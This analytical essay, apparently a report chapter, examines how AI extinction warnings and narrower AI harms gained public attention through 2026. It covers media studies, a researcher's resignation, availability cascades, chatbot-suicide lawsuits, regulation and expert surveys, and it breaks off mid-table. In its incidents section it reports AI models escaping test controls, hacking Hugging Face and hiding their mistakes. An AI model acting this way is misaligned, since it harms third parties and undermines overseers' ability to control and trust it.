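Extinction was still a small part of newspaper coverage of AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzed 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The articles came from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and the average number per month rose from 132 to 842. The study used software to label the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or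 a crime. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels.

To find out which dangers the articles meant, two people each read 400 danger-related sentences, half from before the release and half from after it. One reader judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other got 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses, such as email fraud. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by the first reader's count. Some of these may have alluded to extinction, but the study can't show how many. The study period also ended on May 31, 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so the study missed nearly all of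 the reaction to it.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. It used a language model to find and sort the harms reported in English-language articles from 27 countries. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%. Only 1.9% covered environmental risks, including data centers' energy and water use, which became a major political complaint less than two years later. In a sample the researchers checked, the model had put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category, so the figures for the smaller categories are rough.

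*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, found a similar pattern. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased the most, and those about long-term risks increased less. Most of the articles didn't make a central argument about risk.

Right-leaning outlets paid somewhat more attention to extinction. In the 27-country study, 9.1% of their articles covered existential risk, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looked more closely at American outlets. When right-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI systems, they tended to describe AI wiping out humankind or escaping control, while left-leaning outlets described chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. But right-leaning outlets wrote most often about misuse, and some of those articles were complaints that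 governments would use AI to spread left-wing views.

### The quiet period

Warnings continued from 2024, but fewer people responded. Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the same month. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon reinstated him. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw all this as office politics.

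In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes its argument. A critical review by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas program, objected that the argument depended on too many things nobody could foresee. The reviewers also considered themselves qualified to assess only the book's claims about why people underestimate disasters. The superintelligence statement followed in October, and its signers included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist.

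The following March, Soares appeared on a Canadian research center's podcast in an episode titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026). Its introduction suggested that people had got used to AI, started using it for work, school and their children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world.

The essayist Rohit Krishnan, who had always found the extinction argument fanciful, gave his explanation in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*. Some governments had set a threshold of training computing power above which a model counted as potentially dangerous. Developers passed those thresholds, some let anyone download the resulting models, and no disaster followed. OpenAI's GPT-5 then disappointed many people, and companies that tried to adopt AI ran into the same delays as with every other new technology. These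 events were good evidence against predictions of catastrophe at those thresholds, but much weaker evidence about systems more capable than the ones people had tried.

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, had done much to promote concern about extinction. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (May 2026), Hutchinson observed that they now seemed more interested in other risks from AI. She suggested this was because alignment had come to look more promising and American politics worse, but she also thought the reasons might be partly sociological.

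The evidence for a quiet period is mostly impressions like these. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues stop in October 2024, so they can't show whether newspapers dropped the subject afterward.

Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He warned in his letter that the world was in peril, but he blamed a "whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI, and he drew on the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). AI researchers and commentators searched the letter for hints about what had gone wrong at Anthropic, but it contained little of interest to other readers.

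### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In his first post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his third, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

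He didn't accuse either company of a specific wrong. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. The Next Web pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Senators from both parties responded within about two days, and the country singer Sheryl Crow told her followers to take Coxon seriously. On September 13 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than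 he disagreed, though paddo points out that he had just published an essay rejecting a halt to training. Two days later *TIME* published Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), which describes the alarm within the industry and the difficulty of acting on it.

The explicit claim about extinction spread less widely on X than the accusation against the companies. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views on September 10 for the third post, which made the extinction claim. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) reports that the first post, which made the accusation, had passed 150 million that day. Many people must have learned about the extinction claim from the news.

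### Why Coxon and not Sharma?

Coxon's claim was not new. Musk had already put the risk as high as 20%, and Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Earlier warnings did differ in what they said. Leike complained about one company's priorities and Sharma about the state of the world, while Coxon told readers that two companies were gambling with their lives. Lichtenberg therefore goes too far in calling Leike's resignation post nearly identical to Coxon's. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that fear attracts attention because it is the simplest story. Simplicity may have helped, but the 2023 extinction statement was simpler and the book's title was blunter.

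Coxon also did not persuade people with new evidence. Forlini complained that he offered no documents, no examples and nothing for regulators to act on. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, made a related objection using the formula *R* = *H* × *E* × *V*, where *R* is the risk, *H* the probability of a hazard, *E* the value of what it threatens and *V* how vulnerable that thing is. Benthall objects that extinction warnings make *E* enormous by including all future human life, but describe *H* only as "AI". That is a fair criticism of seven posts on X, although longer versions of the argument do explain how the hazard would arise. The security writer Nathan Hamiel was harsher, calling the claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026).

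Coxon's personal standing doesn't explain much either, since Hinton's was far higher. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, which protected him from the charge of profiting from the company, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had spent four months at Anthropic. The political scientist Ian Bremmer thought it was six weeks and wondered how Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion so fast. Osterhout reproduces Bremmer's reply in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026).

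Paddo thinks support from colleagues made the difference. When earlier safety researchers resigned, their companies mostly kept quiet, so readers had only one person's word. This time a senior employee publicly agreed and added a number. This explanation is plausible, but senior people had backed warnings before. Company heads signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It is also hard to tell how much of the attention came from the replies, since some colleagues may have replied only because the post had already spread widely.

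Opposition to the data centers that run AI helps explain the timing. Lichtenberg reports that polls showed Americans evenly split three ways on data centers until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed a data center in their own area. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter, and the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict construction over the summer.

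People who are already angry with AI companies about their electricity bills may be more willing to believe an insider who calls those companies reckless. Data centers weren't a political issue when Hinton left Google, so his warning couldn't benefit from that anger. But this explanation is based on timing, and Lichtenberg cites no survey showing that opponents of data centers were more likely to share Coxon's post or to fear extinction.

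People also had more recent reasons to worry about AI. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Forlini thinks these incidents made the idea of AI going rogue tangible. Lambert says that the incidents and AI's scientific breakthroughs had made people more receptive by September than they were to earlier warnings.

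Coxon's posts combined four conditions that had each appeared in other warnings: a frightening claim, support from insiders, an audience that already distrusted the companies, and a recent example. The 2023 statement had senior signers and an explicit claim about extinction, but it came before the backlash and the incidents. *Pacing the Frontier* had senior signers and came after the public had turned against data centers and OpenAI's models had escaped, but it asked for tools to pace development, a request unlikely to frighten people. The combination fits the record better than any single cause, but with only nine warnings to compare, it is easy to find a combination that fits, and luck may have played a large part.

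### How an availability cascade works

Repetition can also persuade people by itself. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) built on the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to think an event is more likely when they can easily recall an example. They explained how other people's statements can make a danger come to mind more and more easily.

Their example concerns an abandoned waste dump:

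1. Ames says that the dump is dangerous.
2. Barr has serious doubts, but believes it because Ames seems to.
3. Cotton would have called the idea silly, but takes it seriously once both Ames and Barr believe it.
4. Douglas sees three alarmed people and agrees without further thought.
5. Entin hears that all his friends agree and decides that they can't all be wrong.

Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. Entin thinks he is relying on four people's judgment, but three of them were following the fourth, Ames. None of them is being foolish, because people who know little about a subject often do well to trust others.

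Some people also agree in public with things they privately doubt, because they don't want to look stupid or callous. This produces a reputational cascade. The two kinds of cascade reinforce each other, because a listener who can't tell that someone is pretending counts that person as another believer. An availability cascade combines both, usually after a striking event. Each new statement makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely, and more people speak up. News organizations add to the effect because reports of danger attract an audience. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", whether their reasons are selfish or generous.

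Much of this fits the reaction to Coxon. Few of his readers could judge a claim about superintelligence for themselves, and a cascade of mistaken belief requires such an audience. The subject first came up in Forlini's group chat of non-technology reporters when a friend who covers the arts asked her about the "impending AI apocalypse".

There is some evidence of planning too. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, but claims in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that an organized network of activists was behind the publicity. Even if he is right, organization alone would not explain the reaction, because activists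 also organized the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and neither caused anything like it. Lichtenberg says chance events, such as which accounts share a post first, can decide whether it spreads widely.

A cascade doesn't show whether a warning is true, because it works the same way whether or not the dump is poisonous. Entin's confidence depends on how many people seem to agree, and perhaps nobody he has listened to has tested the water. Ames, however, may have tested it. Pointing out that millions of people believed Coxon because others did explains how the belief spread, but it doesn't answer the argument for it.

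Coxon's colleagues supplied some evidence, mainly about what people in the labs believe. Coxon had claimed that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone, and Hubinger was in a good position to confirm this. Those beliefs don't establish that AI will kill everyone, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal estimate.

Cascades can also lead people to ignore a serious danger. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a woman who is worried about a toxic site but pretends to be calm, because a powerful newspaper columnist who could damage her career has said there is nothing to fear. If enough people do the same, most of the public may dismiss a grave risk. Media neglect can have a similar effect. In 1996, collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States, but the news media rarely mentioned deer while constantly covering waste dumps.

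The quiet period may have been partly due to people at the labs hiding their concerns. Coxon alleged that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Open noted in *'AI could kill us all'* that nobody can independently verify this claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the burst of agreement from lab employees a preference cascade, meaning that people revealed what they already believed once others had made it safe. If he is right, their earlier silence had made employees seem less worried than they were.

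But people who work in AI labs also listen mostly to one another, and Kuran and Sunstein point out that close-knit groups can have small cascades of their own. Some of Coxon's colleagues may have reached their views by studying the problem and others by trusting people they respect, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

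## How did misuse and product harms become widely accepted concerns?

Between 2014 and 2026, extinction warnings drew attention in bursts and then lost it. Worries about misuse and product harms grew more steadily, without needing a famous letter or a post with 169 million views. Four features make these narrower concerns easier to accept:

- There is an identifiable victim, often with a name and a photograph.
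- People know the cause, or can at least investigate it.
- A law or institution that already exists can act.
- The remedy doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI.

The extinction concern doesn't fit any of the four features well. It has no victims yet, though everyone would be one, and the cause would be a system that developers haven't built. No consumer agency or court is responsible for preventing human extinction, and many people who accept the argument want a slowdown or a ban. But few of the narrower concerns have all four features either.

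| Concern | Victim | Cause | Existing law or institution | Remedy short of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of chatbot users | Named, often a child | Disputed, but chat logs survive | Courts, state attorneys general, federal consumer agency | Crisis referrals, limits for minors |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Mostly organizations | Criminals and state-backed hackers | Computer-crime law | Closing accounts, restricting access |
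| AI-assisted biological weapons | Mostly hypothetical | Familiar, except for how much AI adds | Weapons law | Refusals, restricting access |
| AI agents that misbehave | Companies, public bodies, some users | Partly understood | Consumer-protection law | Security controls, disclosure |
| Extinction | None yet | Predicted | None designed for it | Disputed |

### Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that ChatGPT had affirmed his suicidal thoughts during months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November court filing, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

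His death and others like it seem to have interested people in regulation when earlier warnings hadn't. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to AI. The paper suggests two explanations. One is the availability heuristic, which also helps explain how alarm spreads in a cascade. The other is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives. Most parents can do this more easily with the death of a child than with a machine takeover.

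The timing is suggestive, though search data can't show why people searched. Trippenbach and colleagues, who take extinction seriously, also had the practical aim of finding out which messages would lead the public to demand regulation. Messages about jobs and children did best in their tests. Ten months after they published, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his posts showed that a warning about extinction can also attract a huge audience.

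Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming romantically attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters. In early 2026, Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits over self-harm and suicide among teenagers, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Settlements compensate families without determining whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

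It is hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a suicide, because a suicide rarely has a single cause. But lawyers have an unusual kind of evidence, a written record of the conversations, so a jury can read the messages a child received and see when they were sent. People can therefore accept that the chatbot's role is worth investigating before anyone has proved it.

### The sale of Character.AI

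Investors had once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and set about selling its assets. The lawsuits came before the bankruptcy, but that doesn't show they caused it.

The assets included users' conversations. State attorneys general said these came from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether the company has any right to the data. Forty-two attorneys general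 moved to block the sale.

The auction went ahead anyway, and the winning bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November. The judge had made Character.AI reveal that a New York investment firm was behind the bidder. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI valued the bid at more than $32 million and said that the transfer would exclude under-18s' accounts and data. Cash makes up $24.7 million of the bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In early December the sale still needed the court's approval.

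Although bankruptcy law was not designed to protect lonely teenagers, the attorneys general could use it to intervene within weeks. The case already had a judge, a timetable and a procedure for objections, so they did not have to wait for a legislature to pass a law about AI.

### Suing over a promise of safety

On October 14, 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyzes the new complaints, which share long identical passages because the states used the same lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions.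 They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

This approach makes causation easier to establish. Parents have to show that the chatbot contributed to a particular death to win a wrongful-death case, while a state suing over deception can generally concentrate on whether the company's claims were misleading. The states also had experience with similar cases. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the accusations resemble those that states made against Meta over social media, which ended in a settlement in August 2026.

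Private lawsuits have also multiplied. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, had already worked with other lawyers to file a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts, which have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding. The group filed four more that October. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and Tech Justice Law (2026) opened its press release with a parent's words about OpenAI being allowed to talk to children: "I can no longer talk to mine." In June, a mother had alleged that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, as CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

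In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they argue that the chatbot was in effect practicing medicine without a license. Their argument would extend licensing rules much older than AI to cover a chatbot.

These are all allegations, and OpenAI may defeat some of them. Fewer people reached the same conclusion independently than the number of lawsuits suggests, because one group of lawyers wrote for eight states and another filed many of the private lawsuits.

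### Reminders every three hours

California had by then passed a law on companion chatbots, AI systems designed to meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, and it took effect the following January. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referring users to crisis services. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

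The law doesn't restrict how capable a model may be, so a legislator who thinks superintelligence is nonsense could vote for it, and a company that sells chatbots to adults could accept it. It is less clear whether a reminder every three hours helps a lonely teenager much. A remedy can win wide support because it imposes little burden, which may mean that it also changes little.

Federal officials have relied on older powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can check a company's advertised claims that its product is safe. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded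 documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A consumer-protection inquiry could therefore affect frontier models without the agency having to take a position on extinction risk.

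The FTC's investigation of AI labs is striking because President Trump had encouraged AI companies to police themselves. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that news of it came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The investigation is less convincing as evidence that the government had accepted a new concern, because a subpoena gathers information and doesn't establish wrongdoing, and politics may have influenced the choice of targets. Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government.

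### Hackers and 153 novices

AI-assisted cyberattacks are easy to accept as a concern for most of the same reasons as chatbot harms, although the victims are usually institutions, which get less sympathy than a child does. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to target about 30 organizations and broken into a few. Governments already prosecute hacking, whether or not it involves AI, and a developer can close a hacker's account and stay in business.

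Misuse is hard to prevent because a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it. One approach is to give different customers different versions of a model. In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the general public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

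Companies and governments treat AI-assisted biological weapons as a grave danger, although the harm remains mostly hypothetical. This complicates the idea that a concern needs victims to be widely accepted. Other features of the threat help explain why it is taken seriously. People know that germs kill and that attackers have used them, as in 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Laws and a treaty already forbid such weapons. AI would add one new element to a known threat, and researchers can test how much difference it makes.

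*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices did biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and some without. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of the tasks.

This is good evidence against the claim that any amateur with a 2025 chatbot could easily do advanced laboratory work, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. If 153 people were split into two roughly equal groups, a difference between 50% and 65% completing a task would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so a trial of this size can miss an improvement that would worry a security official. An average for novices is also weak evidence about people who already have training.

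The trial's date is a larger limitation, because newer models were not tested. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for help with novel ones. These are a company's judgments about its own products, so they are weaker evidence of what the models can do than a trial would be.

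The trial's result and the later safeguards are compatible. The models have changed, and developers have a reason to act before they have proof, because annoying some biologists with unnecessary refusals is much less harmful than risking deaths. Believers in existential risk make the same argument for acting under uncertainty. Sceptics find it easier to accept in this case because the precaution causes little inconvenience and the danger is familiar.

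### When the product broke into another company

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their controls and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, described the incident as a security test in which an AI agent "ran amok". OpenAI first understood it mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

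Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI disclosed six further cases in September, including models that hid their mistakes. The company also promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days of when they were ready to be disclosed. Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior. By then the known episodes included a breach of an Australian government website and the leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

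The typical incident was less serious than the total makes it sound. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some happened in tests designed to provoke bad behavior. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces a large number of incidents. But many hadn't become public, and Mills' sources expected the count to rise.

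Loss of control had lacked identifiable victims and causes that engineers could investigate. The incidents had both, and their victims included Hugging Face and the users whose images leaked. Customers could also now complain as they would about any defective product. The eight states made roughly that kind of complaint in their lawsuits, which cite the Hugging Face incident and raise the danger of agents acting against a user's intentions. Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The FTC, a consumer agency, requested documents about security incidents, which covered similar events.

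People who disagree about extinction can also agree on many of the fixes. Many security experts told Fried and Sabin that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, thought the cause was both inadequate controls and models that had advanced faster than the company expected. Some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off. Other executives and researchers had little confidence that companies could prevent every problem, because a model that is very good at finishing tasks may find a way to finish one that no human thought to block.

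The incidents are consistent with both the security experts' view that they are a reliability problem companies can fix with better engineering and the more pessimistic view that they are an early sign of a problem engineering may not keep up with. Systems pursued outcomes their developers didn't intend and in some cases hid what they had done, and both behaviors are part of the existential-risk argument. But the incidents don't show a full loss of control, since OpenAI found out what its models had done and paused training of its most capable ones.

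Calling the incidents product failures brought in many people who would never have signed a statement about extinction. It may also lead them to expect a patch to solve the problem, but an engineer who fixes the fault behind one escape may still not know whether a more capable model would find another.

### An extinction claim under consumer law

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco and tried to extend the product-safety argument to the risk of human extinction. The consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press).

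The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves. The nonprofits describe advanced models as "unsafe products", including "ones that could kill us all".

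The suit has only some of the features that helped the narrower cases. The plaintiffs point to recent incidents to identify victims. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with the July escape and lists other incidents, including a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police. The next paragraph brings up extinction, referring to "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". Public Citizen's press release for a wider audience, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline but not extinction.

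The plaintiffs mostly rely on the defendants' own statements to establish the cause. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Anthropic's share-sale filing, where the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is clever, because the companies will find it awkward to call their own leaders alarmists. But a chief executive's guess doesn't explain how extinction would happen. The filing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because companies list risks generously in case investors sue over any they leave out.

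The nonprofits may have difficulty using the law they sued under. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to, which is hard to do when the harm, human extinction, has not happened. The nonprofits may be able to rely on a 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court that an organization can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time and other resources to respond to a threat to its mission. As of the day after the nonprofits sued, no court had ruled on their claims and no defendant had filed a response.

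The suit differs most from the others in the remedy it seeks. A judge could order OpenAI to refer suicidal users to a crisis line without deciding anything about the future of AI. A freeze on the industry would be much harder to justify with a leaked image or a false police report. The plaintiffs need the extinction claim to make a freeze seem proportionate, and a court will find that claim the hardest to test. A judge persuaded only by the incidents could order something much smaller, such as better containment during testing.

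Existing law can also work against safety measures. In September, after leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of harming paying subscribers by illegally agreeing to one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Both lawsuits rely on laws that govern competition and treat AI as a product, but one alleges harm from building more powerful models and the other from building them too slowly.

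## What do AI researchers worry about?

The nonprofits that sued to freeze AI development quoted a few famous people on the danger of extinction. Surveys can show what less famous researchers think, but two of the largest seem to contradict each other. In one, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. In the other, only about 3% of answers named existential risk as the greatest worry. The first led to headlines about AI wiping out humanity. The person who sorted the answers to the second wrote an article on whether AI researchers were concerned about an existential threat, and answered, "Our survey suggests not".

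### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the first survey in October 2023. The group tried to write to everyone who had published the year before in six leading conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It offered $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk.

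A team at University College London (UCL) ran the second survey in the summer of 2024 and reported it in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team drew names from an online repository of papers and offered no payment. Its sample was broader than the first survey's because it included scientists who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it.

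| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Invitations | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses analyzed | 2,778 | 4,260, including 3,718 answers about worries |
| Response rate | 15% | 7.6% counting everyone who started, 4.3% counting those analyzed |
| Question | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
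| Main result | Median of 5% | 10.6% malicious use, 3.4% existential risk |

Low response rates matter if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Enthusiasts for the subject therefore can't have produced the figure by themselves. This result doesn't account for researchers who ignored the invitation because they think such surveys are pointless. The UCL team acknowledges that its own respondents probably selected themselves to some degree.

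### Dietterich declines

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. Dietterich pointed out that not every researcher accepts this, and said that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

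He is right that researchers disagree about the assumption. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. But the assumption appeared in a question about the overall effect of such machines, where the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. Three other questions asked directly about extinction or disempowerment without making that assumption, and their medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. The answers were therefore no lower without the assumption, although respondents had imagined such machines earlier in the survey and may have kept them in mind.

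Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, an objection that is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace largely concedes the point about forecasting, but she defends the survey by saying that people had often claimed nobody who works in AI was worried, and that rough guesses are enough to refute that.

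The forecasts look rough. In 2023, respondents' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 22 years. Three years later, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cited OpenAI's new mathematical results and a *Le Monde* headline quoting the reaction "They have annihilated my field of research". Researchers who misjudged the speed of progress that badly may also have misjudged the danger, though we can't infer from this whether they overestimated or underestimated it.

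### How wording changes the answer

The survey randomly gave each respondent one of the three extinction questions, so differences between the answers mostly reflect the wording.

| Respondents estimated the probability of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
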